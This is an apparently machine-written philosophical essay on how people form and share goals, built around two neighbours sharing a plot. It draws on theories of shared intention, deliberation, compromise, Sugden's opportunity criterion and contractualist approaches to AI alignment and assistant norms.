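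For most of the first year on the plot, Mara and Tom had mainly each other, and neither yet loved the garden. Their case differs somewhat from Callard's, in which someone else usually has the value first, and from Chang's, in which a person can commit himself alone.

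## The view that goals are formed together

Some philosophers think that people who work or talk together can form a goal that none of them had beforehand and that no teacher passed on. Mara and Tom's garden is an example if what each came to want depended on what the other asked for, noticed and enjoyed along the way. In that case, even careful separate interviews in March would not have revealed the goal, because neither of them had it yet. The process often starts more simply, when one person learns of another's need and decides to help meet it.

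### Taking up another person's need

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) distinguished sympathy from commitment. In sympathy, another person's good or bad fortune affects one's own welfare, as when someone feels ill on hearing about torture. In commitment, a person chooses something he expects to leave him worse off than an available alternative. For example, someone may feel no worse on hearing about torture, but think it is wrong and be ready to do something to stop it. Sen was attacking the principle that self-interest alone moves every economic agent, which he took from the economist Edgeworth, as *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) notes.

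Sen illustrated the difference with two boys, A and B, who find a large apple and a small one. A tells B to choose, and B takes the large apple. A is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one. B asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. If A's politeness had come from sympathy, he would have lost nothing by B's choice. His annoyance suggests that he was prepared to make a sacrifice and expected the same of B.

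Tom may have dropped the parking plan out of sympathy or out of commitment. He acted from sympathy if he couldn't have enjoyed a parking space while thinking of his neighbour shut indoors. He acted from commitment if he expected dropping the plan to leave him worse off, because he would still be circling the block at night and didn't yet care about the garden he would get instead.

Sen thought that action from sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, because it serves the sympathetic person's own welfare. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that altruism is compatible with sympathy as well as with commitment. That seems right. Tom may feel better once the neighbour has somewhere to sit, but that is because he wanted her to have it, and her comfort can still be his aim.

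In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen also argued that a person can help with someone else's goal without making it his own. His example is an airline passenger who is enjoying the sun at his window but lowers the shade so that the man beside him can see his screen and play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is silly and has no wish to promote it. The philosopher Philip Pettit had already objected that someone like this still acts on a goal of his own, which now includes accommodating the other person. On either account, the passenger helps with a goal that he has not adopted.

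In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant described the duty of love as a duty to make other people's ends one's own, provided that these are not immoral. Nobody has to adopt every end of every person, and a helper may decline to provide things that she doubts will make the other person happy. But she must not impose her own idea of happiness on him, unless he is a small child or insane. Kant also held that one person cannot force another to adopt an end. Mara could shame Tom into laying a path for the neighbour's wheelchair, but it would be up to him whether to make the neighbour's comfort his purpose.

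Kant added that someone who often helps other people, and succeeds, eventually comes to love them. This plausibly explains how Tom's concern for the neighbour deepened, but it doesn't explain how he came to love the garden. Both Kant and Sen begin with a need or an end that someone already has, and describe how another person takes it on.

### Counting someone else's payoff

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut formalized this spread of concern in *Interpersonal Relations* (1978). They started from a "given" matrix, which records what each person gets from every combination of choices. They proposed that people transform it into an "effective" matrix, which guides what they do. A person may transform the given matrix out of concern for her partner, but also out of rivalry or a wish for equal shares.

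Suppose Mara and Tom can each work or shirk when the plot needs weeding. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by shirking, whatever the other does, but both do better if both work than if both shirk.

| Mara | Tom | Mara's payoff | Tom's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shirks | Works | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Works | Shirks | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Shirks | Shirks | 1 | 1 | 2 |

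If Mara looks only at her own payoff, she shirks, because she gets 5 rather than 3 when Tom works and 1 rather than 0 when he doesn't. But if both come to count the other's payoff equally with their own, each goes by the total. Working is then better for Mara whatever Tom does, because the total is 6 rather than 5 when he works and 5 rather than 2 when he doesn't. The same holds for Tom, so the dilemma disappears.

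A weaker concern may not be enough. If Mara gives Tom's payoff a weight of w, she prefers to weed when he weeds only if 3 + 3w is more than 5, which requires w to be above two thirds. She prefers to weed when he doesn't if 5w is more than 1 + w, which requires w to be above only one quarter. At a weight of one half, she will weed only if he won't. If Tom gives her payoff the same weight, one of them may end up doing all the weeding.

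This kind of transformation can also reproduce Tom's change of mind about parking. He began with payoffs of 10 for all parking, 7 for the split and 2 for the garden. Suppose the neighbour would get 0, 6 and 15 from these, measured on the same scale, and Tom starts to count her payoffs equally with his own. His totals become 10, 13 and 17, so he favours the garden, by the same margins as when his payoffs changed to 2, 5 and 9.

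But if the neighbour moves away, her payoffs drop out of the sum, so Tom is back at 10, 7 and 2 and should want his parking spaces again. That may well be true if she leaves in July. After a year, though, he would keep the garden without her, and no weight on someone else's payoff explains why. In a transformation of this kind, people change whose payoffs they count and how much, but nobody forms a new goal. Nor could everyone's goals consist entirely of concern for other people's goals, because if Tom and Mara each wanted only what the other wanted, neither would have anything to want.

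Counting each other's payoffs also leaves some simple coordination problems unsolved. Suppose working together on Saturday is worth 2 to each of them, working together on Sunday is worth 1, and turning up alone is worth nothing. Adding their payoffs together gives 4, 2 and 0, but Mara still has reason to come on Saturday only if she expects Tom to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposed solution called team reasoning, in which each person asks what would be best for the group, rather than what would be best for her given what the others do. Mara and Tom would then both choose Saturday. But to reason this way they need a ranking of outcomes for the group, and they don't have one while the purpose of the plot is undecided.

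### Intending that "we" do something

Michael Bratman's account of shared intention helps to explain how people can act together before they have such a ranking. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, sets out five conditions that are jointly sufficient for two people to share an intention. In his example, they are going to Boston:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel there together.
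2. Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention, which rules out locking the other person in the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that each respond to what the other does.
4. Other things being equal, each will keep this intention if, and only if, the other does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

Bratman thinks that cooperation in a fuller sense also requires people to support each other. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the three features Bratman gave in 1992 as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman illustrates a lack of support with two singers who each intend to perform a duet, but would not help if the other stumbled over a note.

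On this account, another person's need can become one's own concern without sympathy or moral duty. If one traveller can't manage her luggage, her companion has a reason to carry it, because he intends that they both get to Boston and she won't get there without help. But he takes up her need as a means to that end, so the account gives him no further reason to care about her suitcases once they arrive.

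People do not need to settle the details of a joint goal first, just as the house painters do not need to have chosen a colour. Bratman adds that anyone with a partial plan is under rational pressure to fill it in as the time for action approaches, so if Mara and Tom shared an intention to do something useful with the plot, they would be under pressure to decide what. Bratman also counts conversation as a joint activity, so they could start with even less, sharing only an intention to talk about what to do.

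His account is less helpful about how joint goals change. He holds that rational planners don't reopen their plans without new information. The neighbour's situation was new information, so Tom had good reason to reopen the parking plan, but consistency and coherence would not have determined what should replace it. Since people can act together for different reasons, Mara and Tom could also have met all five conditions for a year without either coming to care about the garden for its own sake. The conditions describe a setting in which people can form goals together, but they don't explain how people form them.

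### Goals that neither person can drop alone

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that Bratman leaves out what people who act together owe each other. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are out for a walk, and Jack pulls so far ahead that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but a stranger on the same path would not be. Gilbert concludes that Jack has an obligation to Sue that comes from a joint commitment. People make a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together, and they can end it only if everyone agrees. No ceremony is needed, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* gives the example of one person proposing something and another answering "Sure".

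Two people who hold a goal by joint commitment hold it as a pair, and Gilbert thinks they can do so even if neither has it as a personal goal. For example, two friends may keep up a weekly dinner that each would privately like to drop, because neither feels entitled to cancel it alone.

Bratman replies that obligations often come with shared intentions but are not essential to them. Two raiders can pillage a village together, though it is hard to see how a lazy one could owe his partner more effort in looting it. Bratman also imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand enthusiasts who insist they have no obligations to each other but still play beautifully together. Gilbert answers that the obligations she means are not moral, and that they exist even among raiders and even when one party has coerced the other into joining. Her critics find this hard to accept, and some suspect that "joint commitment"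 is a new name for the obligations rather than an explanation of them.

Her condition that everyone must agree to a change is a particular problem for open goals. If Mara and Tom had jointly committed in March to splitting the plot, Tom would have needed Mara's permission to give up his half. He ought to have told her, especially if she had helped to pay for the asphalt, but it seems too strong to say that the parking plan bound him until she agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a weaker proposal by Abraham Roth that gives people more room to learn as they go. On his view, any participant may revise a joint intention when circumstances change, and the others go along unless they think there has been a mistake.

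We may not need to choose one account for every case. Butterfill (2025) argues that each of three main strategies for explaining shared intention correctly describes some phenomena that the others can't. Meshing plans seem enough to explain the quartet, whereas the two friends with the weekly dinner feel something much more like Gilbert's commitment. But neither account explains in much detail how two people decide what to commit to.

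### Deciding together

Andrea Westlund argues in *Deciding Together* (2009) that people who deliberate together come to accept certain considerations as reasons for them as a pair. Kisolo-Ssonko, in *Love, Plural Subjects & Normative Constraint*, illustrates this with Westlund's example of a couple planning a holiday. One of them loves culture and the other loves beer, but they settle on Majorca because, as a couple, they want to go somewhere hot. Two strangers who had won a trip on a game show and had to agree on one destination would instead look for the place that best satisfied both sets of preferences.

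The couple considered their individual preferences but did not treat the best overlap between them as the answer. A good negotiator might have done so and suggested Munich, which has both museums and beer. According to Westlund, the couple's discussion ends when they create a shared reason by accepting it together, so neither could have discovered that reason beforehand. This account comes closer than Bratman's or Gilbert's to explaining how a joint goal gets its content.

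Westlund thinks that people who deliberate together in this way want a relationship of mutual concern, in which neither cares about the other merely as a means. Each person must accept something as "our" reason, and their own reasons for accepting it must also be consistent with that concern. If one partner agrees to Majorca only to stop the other from sulking, the two have reached a decision but have not made it together in her sense.

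Westlund also thinks that such decisions remain open to revision as the couple reflect and learn more, and that each partner keeps some discretion over whether to follow through. Kisolo-Ssonko objects that this makes shared goals too easy to escape. If Mary turns round on the way to the airport, Clare can fairly tell Mary that she can't go home, because they said they were going to Majorca. Clare should be willing to discuss the plan again if Mary has realized that she hates hot nights, but that doesn't mean the plan lapsed as soon as Mary changed her mind.

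Kisolo-Ssonko then compares three couples in which one partner turns back. Bill and Ted have been in love for a few months but live apart, Clare and Mary have been happy together for twenty-five years, and Patrick and Madeleine are drifting apart after thirty years together. He suggests that breaking the plan would feel worst to Mary, less bad to Madeleine and least bad to Ted, even though Ted is infatuated and Madeleine no longer gets much out of her relationship. He concludes that people become bound to a "we" by degrees, as more of each person's life makes sense only within it. This conclusion rests on a judgement about how imaginary people would feel, and he admits that ordinary moral and practical obligations might explain the differences.

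His objection to Westlund is stronger than his explanation of the three couples. Two people can treat a shared goal as binding until they talk again, and also be ready to talk whenever one of them asks. Tom, for example, could have been free to raise the parking with Mara at any time, but not free to let her find out from the soil delivery.

### Friends and carers

People also form goals together without deliberating. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argue in *Friendship and the Self* (1998) that close friends are distinctively open to being directed and interpreted by each other. Direction means that a friend's interests become reasons to act, in a way that a stranger's would not. Tom, for example, goes to a seed fair only because Mara is going. Interpretation means that a friend's view of a person affects how that person sees himself and, over time, what he is like. In one of their examples,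 Judy teases John about always wanting to be right. He hadn't noticed this, but he recognizes it as true, and it may become a running joke between them that changes how he behaves.

Cocking and Kennett call this the drawing view, because each friend partly draws the other. It competes with the old idea that a friend is a second self, which Lippitt (2007), in *Cracking the mirror*, finds in Kierkegaard. Lippitt argues that this idea rests on the common but mistaken assumption that friendship depends largely on likeness. If friends draw each other, they can start out quite different and become who they are partly through the friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) likewise gives friends' help in shaping who we are as one reason friendship is so important.

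The drawing view makes sense of a change that neither Mara nor Tom planned. Mara calls Tom the patient one because he will spend an hour untangling beans, and he starts taking on the slow jobs. He keeps stopping to talk to passers-by, and she begins to think of the garden as a place where people stop. By the end of the year, they want a garden with a bench near the gate and plenty of slow pruning to do, though in March neither could have said they wanted this.

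Goals formed in this way can be bad. In *Friendship and Moral Danger* (2000), Cocking and Kennett discuss the film *Death in Brunswick*, in which Carl accidentally kills a man and his friend Dave helps him get rid of the body. They think that Dave acts as a good friend would, and that friendship can therefore lead people into serious wrongdoing. The openness that let Tom acquire a love of gardening could also have led him to take up a bad goal.

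The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik writes about parents and children, a less equal relationship in which the child may hardly have goals yet. In *The Gardener and the Carpenter* (2016), she contrasts parents who try to build a particular kind of adult, as a carpenter works to a plan, with parents who provide a safe and rich place for a child to develop in unpredictable ways. In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023), she includes in care enabling another person to form and pursue their own goals.

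A father who takes his two-year-old to the beach, for example, may have no idea what she will want to do there. She picks up a stone, and soon she is collecting grey ones and he is carrying them. He wanted her to find something to care about, and she has made that goal specific. Kelley and Thibaut's method could not have represented this in advance, because she had no payoff from grey stones for him to count. Kant's rule that a helper must go by the other person's idea of happiness also gives him little guidance, which may be why Kant made an exception for small children. The father still influences what she comes to want, since he chose the beach, but he is caring for her in Gopnik's sense only if he would have been just as willing to help her collect shells.

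### Bare and deep compromise

Mutual influence of this kind is gradual and mostly friendly, but people who disagree openly can also change their goals out of regard for each other. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), Henry Richardson calls this deep compromise and contrasts it with bare compromise, in which people keep their existing goals and accept an arrangement that gives each of them part of what they want.

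Suppose Mara wants to keep the garden gate locked because children have been trampling the strawberries, and Tom wants it left open so that the children can play. They could split the difference by opening it at weekends. This is a bare compromise if Mara still wants the largest possible harvest and Tom still wants a playground. In a deep compromise, both come to want a garden where children learn to grow things, though Mara may lose some fruit and Tom gives up the idea of a playground. They might still open the gate only at weekends, when one of them can be there to help.

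No one could tell from the gate alone which compromise they had made until something changed. If Tom moved away, for example, Mara would lock the gate again after a bare compromise, but after a deep one she would look for someone else to help the children.

A person who revises her ends can still have compromised, even though she now gets what she wants. Mara gave up something she cared about at the time, and did so because it mattered to Tom. If she had read an article about the benefits of gardening for children instead, she might have ended up with the same goal, but she would not have compromised with anyone.

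Deep compromise is not always possible or fair. According to Räikkä (2025) in *When Is It Hard to Compromise?*, many philosophers think it is harder to compromise over principles and deep values than over interests and preferences, an assumption he sets out to reassess. The Loop's *For a fair compromise, don't negotiate, deliberate* proposes that people's concessions should be in proportion to what they have at stake, so that the person with more at stake concedes less. By that standard, a deep compromise can be unfair if Mara gives up an end central to her life and Tom gives up a whim, while a bare compromise can be fair.

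### Are joint goals only preferences about other people?

An economist might say that all of this is just individual preferences about other people. Tom prefers outcomes in which the neighbour can sit outside and he spends his Saturdays with Mara, and Mara has similar preferences. Once a theorist has listed all of these preferences, the word "joint" may seem to describe nothing more.

Preferences and beliefs about other people are probably not enough for cooperation. John Searle illustrated this with a story about business school graduates who have read Adam Smith. Each intends to pursue his own selfish interests, believes that this will play a part in helping humanity, and believes that the others are doing the same. They have matching aims and know it, but they are not acting together. Searle concluded that people who act together have a special kind of intention that cannot be reduced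 to ordinary ones. Bratman thinks that ordinary intentions are enough if they interlock in the right way, and the graduates' intentions don't, since none of them plans to adjust to the others or help them.

Groups can also make decisions that no member would have made alone. In a case based on Pettit's work, three colleagues at an airport will take the train only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough.

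| Colleague | Safe enough? | Quick enough? | Scenic enough? | Take the train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each colleague thinks the train fails a different test, so all three would vote against it. But on each test, two of the three think the train passes, so if they have agreed to decide by their votes on the tests, they will take the train. Pettit argues that a group which reasons like this can have a mind of its own. The example doesn't establish this, because each member may simply intend to keep the group's judgements consistent. Still, nobody could have inferred the decision from the three colleagues' separate conclusions.

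Even if the economist is right about what joint goals consist of, that doesn't explain how people acquire them. Tom's love of the garden may exist entirely in Tom, but he may still have needed a year with Mara to acquire it. The preferences a theorist lists at the end of that year are partly results of it, so the list can't show that Tom had them at the beginning. The economist could say that Tom always preferred whatever he and Mara would decide together, but that preference ranks no options until they decide. Experiments on group deliberation can help answer the separate question of how often talking changes people's goals and not only their beliefs.

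### Whose goals survive

A more worrying objection is that "our" goals may be the stronger person's goals. In the weeding example, suppose that Mara gives Tom's payoff the same weight as her own, while he counts only his. She works no matter what he does, and he shirks, so he gets 5 and she gets nothing. But she values this outcome at 5, compared with 2 if she shirked as well. She therefore has no wish to change anything, and a theorist who looked only at her effective payoffs would find nothing wrong.

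Thomas Hill described a life like this in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). His Deferential Wife wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves wherever his work takes him. She is happy, and proud of serving her family. Her husband could truthfully say that they want the same things, but she tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Some of her contentment may reflect adaptive preferences, which are preferences reduced or changed to fit a person's limited options.

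On Gilbert's account, even a coerced partner is bound by a joint commitment, so the account offers this woman little protection. Kisolo-Ssonko says that people in bad relationships can still feel the force of a "we". These are claims about what joint commitments are, and the fact that some joint commitments are bad doesn't count against them. But they mean that a joint goal is no evidence that the people who have it formed it on equal terms.

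Westlund's requirement of mutual concern does better, because it excludes a husband who treats his wife's agreement as a convenience. It may not exclude one who sincerely cares about her but has never wondered why they always agree. His case seems to require a test that looks beyond his attitudes. Sicilia (2026), in *Love, Fairness, and Sharing a Life*, argues that when loving acts aim at sharing a life, we can properly judge the sharing by standards of fairness, and that this is a way of judging the acts as acts of love. The husband would then have to consider who cooks, who has time to rest and whose career has determined where they live.

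Requiring people never to defer would be too strict. Tom was sensible to thin the seedlings when an experienced gardener told him to, and Jones and Schroeter (2014) defend limited deference among people who deliberate together. The Deferential Wife is different because she defers about everything and her husband hardly ever does. In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003), Westlund suggested a further test, whether a person is ready to answer for her commitments when challenged. A deferential person can pass if she can explain in her own terms why she lives as she does, but if she can only refer the question to her husband, his judgement has replaced hers.

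Tom looks more like the weaker party on the plot than Mara does. She made her goal more precise and got her vegetables, while he gave his up altogether and then came to love what she had wanted. His happiness with the result doesn't show otherwise, because the Deferential Wife is happy too. His happiness would count for more if Mara had also given things up for his sake, as she did with the strawberries, and if he could have refused in June without losing his say over the plot. Neighbours could guarantee him that say from the start, whatever he ended up wanting and whether or not he and Mara came to share a goal.

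## The view that cooperation needs agreed terms, not settled goals

In March, Mara and Tom could have put off deciding what the plot was for and instead agreed that each would control half of it, that neither would block or contaminate the other's half, that either could propose an exchange at any time, and that they would review the arrangement after a year. None of these terms refers to vegetables or parking, so all of them would still have made sense in June, after Tom's goal had changed. Some economists and philosophers think that people whose goals are open can cooperate fairly on this basis. Neither neighbour has to find out what the other wants or try to improve it.

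### Wanting to be free to choose

The economist Robert Sugden has developed this idea in most detail, for markets. Economists usually judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's preferences. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden 2005) calls preferences "considered" if they are coherent and remain stable with experience and reflection. Sugden doubts that people have such preferences about many of the things they choose. In his example, Jane strongly prefers pasta for dinner when asked at 10:00 a.m. and chicken when asked at 10:30. Unless something explains the change, it is hard to say that either preference expresses what she values. In experiments, people who face the same choice twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time.

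Sugden also describes going into a shop on a hot day for a newspaper and noticing some chilled cans of a sweet drink. He is thirsty but usually dislikes sweet drinks, so he hesitates before buying one. He supposes he would not have bought one if the cans had been on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is therefore unconsidered, but on reflection he still values being able to act on such preferences.

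On this account, a person whose particular wants keep changing can still consistently want opportunity. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, which defends his 2018 book, Sugden compares her to a thirty-year-old choosing a pension. The thirty-year-old can't know whether at seventy she will want to go on a cruise or leave her money to a home for stray dogs, but she can see that a larger pension would be better for her than a smaller one. A financial adviser can tell her so without judging how she ought to live.

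Sugden calls his approach contractarian because he addresses citizens who might make agreements with each other, rather than a planner who ranks outcomes on everyone's behalf. He therefore claims only that each citizen has reason to want the rules she lives under to give her opportunity, not that opportunity is what ultimately matters in life.

### A lease and two changes of mind

In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), Sugden turned this idea into a standard for judging economic systems that does not assume people's preferences are coherent. Roughly, a system does well if people can get whatever they might want, as long as they are willing to pay what others require to supply it.

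Suppose the council had divided the plot into parking strips and growing strips, and rented out each one for £60 a year. An agent charges £5 to swap one kind for the other. Tom has £100. He rents a parking strip in March, and can swap in April, in May or in both.

| April | May | What Tom has in June |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps his strip | Keeps his strip | Parking and £40 |
| Exchanges it | Keeps the new one | Growing strip and £35 |
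| Keeps his strip | Exchanges it | Growing strip and £35 |
| Exchanges it | Exchanges it back | Parking and £30 |

If Tom changes his mind twice and plants nothing in between, he ends up with his original strip and £10 less. Economists call a series of trades like this a money pump, and often take it to show that something is wrong with the person's preferences.

But the agent has not removed any of Tom's options. Without the agent, he could only have kept his parking strip and £40, and he can still do that. Sugden (2007), in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, argues that the opportunity to take a series of individually reasonable steps has positive value even if the steps lead to a clear loss. Someone who wanted to protect Tom might forbid exchanges. That would save him £10 if he changed his mind twice, but leave him with a parking strip he didn't want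 if he changed it once. In April, Tom and his protector may not know which will happen.

Competition limits how much Tom loses by changing his mind. If an exchange costs an agent £1 to arrange, rivals will undercut the £5 fee until it is close to £1, and Tom's two changes of mind will cost him about £2. In Sugden's 2004 model, rational traders similarly compete to profit from consumers whose choices are inconsistent, and in equilibrium the economy satisfies the opportunity criterion. An agent without rivals would have no such reason to cut the fee, so this defence applies to competitive markets but not to every arrangement that lets people change their minds.

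The terms can also include protections, if the people protected accept that they need them. Sugden thinks most consumers would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably want a regulator to make the important clauses stand out. He is less sure about mandatory fuel economy targets for carmakers that are justified by the claim that buyers give too little attention to running costs. He argues that if buyers don't think they are making a mistake, a contractarian has no basis for recommending the targets to them.

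### When one person's options reduce another's

The agent's exchanges are easy to approve because they only add to Tom's options. But most changes in terms give some people more options and others fewer. If newcomers to the street also want strips and the rent rises to £90, Tom can afford less, though nobody has broken an agreement with him. Sugden accepts that this is part of how markets work. Everyone can have a wide range of opportunities only if each person's range can grow or shrink with other people's choices.

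In his 2018 book, Sugden therefore also asks what people could achieve by trading. A market meets his criterion if, for any group and any set of trades its members could make among themselves, either the market leaves them free to end up with those results or at least one member could get something clearly better. Suppose Mara has spare tomato plants and Tom has spare compost, and they could swap five plants for one bag. Under the criterion, either they must be free to make the swap or one of them must have a better offer, such as two bags from someone else for Mara's five plants. Checking this doesn't require knowing whether Mara wants compost. Sugden proves that every competitive equilibrium meets the criterion.

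By this measure, removing a barrier between two markets can increase what people are able to achieve together, even if price changes leave some people with fewer options. This is a good reason to remove the barrier, but it may not persuade those who lose. Someone who can no longer afford a strip could fairly ask for terms that take account of how much each person ends up with, which this measure does not.

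### Agreeing without agreeing why

People can often settle terms without agreeing on the reasons for them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), pointed out that people can agree to protect endangered species even if some do so because they think humans have duties to nature and others because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Judges who hold different theories of law can agree on how to decide a case, and on a modest reason for the decision. People can also agree on a general principle but disagree about what it covers, as when they adopt a constitution that guarantees free speech.

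Bratman's legislators, who pass a law for reasons their rivals reject, have made an agreement of this kind. Sunstein's idea also covers people who aren't sure what their own reasons are. He thought such agreements leave room for moral views to develop, while one that spelled out a complete theory might be too rigid when facts or values changed. If Mara and Tom had written into their terms that the plot was for "the residents' convenience", Tom's change of mind in June would have reopened the whole agreement. Terms that cover only who controls which half can stay in place when he changes his mind.

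When an agreement leaves out the reasons behind it, cases its terms don't cover are harder to settle. Suppose the disabled neighbour can reach Mara's half only by a path across Tom's, and Tom would rather not give up the ground. The agreement has no terms about paths for other people, and since Mara and Tom never discussed why they were sharing the plot, they have no common principle to go by. Leaving the reasons out also favours the people who made the agreement. The neighbour had no part in it, and if Mara and Tom avoid discussing what the plot is for, they may never consider who else has a claim to it.

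### Terms that each person can accept

Contractualist philosophers ask whether terms of cooperation are acceptable to everyone they affect. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. He imagined people choosing its basic rules behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them their place in society and even what they think makes life worth living. They can't bargain for their particular goals because they don't know what those are, so Rawls supposed that they want "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. He later emphasized that people also have an interest in being able to form and revise their idea of a good life.

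In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tests an action by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. The reasons that count are ones people have because of their position, not their particular tastes. Anyone sharing the plot could reasonably reject a principle that let either neighbour asphalt all of it without telling the other. Whatever she wanted to do there, the principle would let someone else end her use of the plot without warning.

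One objection to this approach is that people need interests in order to negotiate, and someone with no settled goals seems to have none. Rawls and Scanlon answer that general interests are enough. Sugden gives a similar answer in *Measuring Opportunity*. He accepts that people agreeing on rules need some unit for measuring their interests, and he proposes to measure a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, rather than the preferences she happens to have. But he is wary of Rawls's imagined contractors because he thinks they resemble the perfectly rational chooser that some economists imagine inside each real person.

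People can settle a lot by considering their general interests, but that isn't enough when the options differ in kind. Suppose one half of the plot is sunny with deep soil, and the other is shady but firm and next to the road, so each half suits different uses. Mara can't say which would give her more opportunity until she has some idea whether she wants a harvest. The familiar rule that one person divides and the other chooses works well for people who know nothing of each other's goals, but it has the same limit, because the chooser has to know something about her own.

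Thomas Nagel objected in "Rawls on Justice" (1973) that primary goods are more useful to people with individual plans than to people whose idea of a good life depends on a particular kind of shared society. A small version of this problem arises if Mara and Tom each control half of the plot. Either of them can easily have a private garden, but the common garden they came to love needs both halves and a lot of work together. These terms would not have forbidden the common garden, but they might have made Mara and Tom less likely ever to want it.

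### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the contractualist view to AI, partly because they object that alignment methods treat people's preferences as static and independent of each other's. A parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent wants, and a feminist may want a norm of equality upheld for its own sake. A designer could give weight to other people's utility in one person's utility function, much as Kelley and Thibaut did with their payoffs. But such a function doesn't show whether that person welcomes their influence, which matters because some social norms are oppressive.

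Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. They think training already works partly in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that score well. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would have liked it for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat the ratings as evidence of a standard for good answers.

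The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that she wants the same things in different settings. If her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend that one is best. It puts her values ahead of her immediate requests when the two conflict, and it lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm someone.

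Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate these norms. The main alternative is to add up everyone's preferences. Harsanyi showed that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, a system that always respects unanimous preferences must maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, each U on the right is one person's utility function and each w is the weight that person gets. To use the formula, a designer needs a complete utility function for every person and a way to compare them. If one of the people is Mara before the soil test, the sum is undefined, like the products in Nash's bargaining model. Mara could still negotiate what a gardening assistant may do without her permission.

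Adding up preferences can also give the wrong people a say. If developers asked users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories, most might say yes. A contractualist could instead let the copyright holders veto it, because the users' enjoyment does not outweigh the copyright holders' claim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that, in practice, companies and governments with different interests are more likely to accept limited common standards than to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially.

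Proponents of this view have several replies to the worry that people won't agree. When one person's AI system hardly affects anyone else, people can use different systems. When the risks to others are serious, people may at least agree on minimum safety standards. A system could also follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated, so that they don't have to negotiate every case.

The last reply weakens some of the approach's appeal. To work out what Mara would have agreed to in March, a machine has to assume something about what she wanted, though she had not yet decided. If it assumes only general interests, such as not losing the plot without notice, it has little basis for dividing the sunny and shady halves. "Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment" (2025), by Sydney Levine and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, develops the idea by proposing that AI systems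 approximate the agreements people would reach, using quick rules in some cases and more careful reasoning in others. This makes hypothetical agreements easier to estimate, but it doesn't supply interests that people have yet to form.

### Which of Tom's goals should it help with?

A role norm such as "help the user" is also incomplete when the user's goals are changing. Suppose that in March, Tom asks an assistant to have the parking spaces ready by August. In June, he says he feels bad about the neighbour, but he doesn't cancel anything. The contractor wants the order confirmed by Friday. Confirming would help Tom with his stated goal, while waiting would help with the goal he seems to be moving towards. The rule that his values take priority over his requests favours waiting only if his concern for the neighbour is one of his values and his wish to stop circling the block either isn't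 one or matters less.

A more detailed norm could require the assistant to ask Tom before taking any step that would be hard to reverse. That rule is sensible and works without a theory of which goal is really his. But if he can't decide by Friday, the assistant still has to confirm the order or let it lapse, and either default favours one of his goals. Human roles have the same gap. The doctors in Emanuel and Emanuel's four models all try to help the patient, but they differ over what helping her involves. Agreed terms can specify who decides and when to ask, but choosing between conflicting earlier and later goals takes a further principle.

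### Cooperation between people who use machines

Terms of cooperation include more than written rules. Drivers at a junction rely on traffic law, but also on habits of politeness, indicator lights and windscreens they can see each other through. The term "cooperative interface", from an argument in the ethics of AI, covers this whole arrangement of norms, institutions and technology, which makes cooperation easier or harder and favours some forms of it over others. Traffic lights and a four-way stop both prevent collisions, but the four-way stop depends more on drivers paying attention to each other.

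The argument's main claim is that even an AI system that does exactly what its users want can damage cooperation between people. It starts from the premise that the basic cooperation on which a fair society depends is good in itself. No proof is given for this premise, only the observation that social contract theories such as Rawls's take it for granted. Cooperation at work matters partly because many people learn there how to get on with strangers who differ from them, which supports this wider cooperation.

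One kind of damage is to the networks through which people know and rely on each other. Before electronic trading, Chicago futures traders stood in a pit and shouted their orders, and it mattered to have a good reputation and return favours. On an electronic exchange, traders can deal without knowing who is on the other side, or whether it is a program. Another kind of damage is to social norms. People tend to assign a gender to robots and voice assistants, so a polite female voice that always obeys might affect what its users expect of women.

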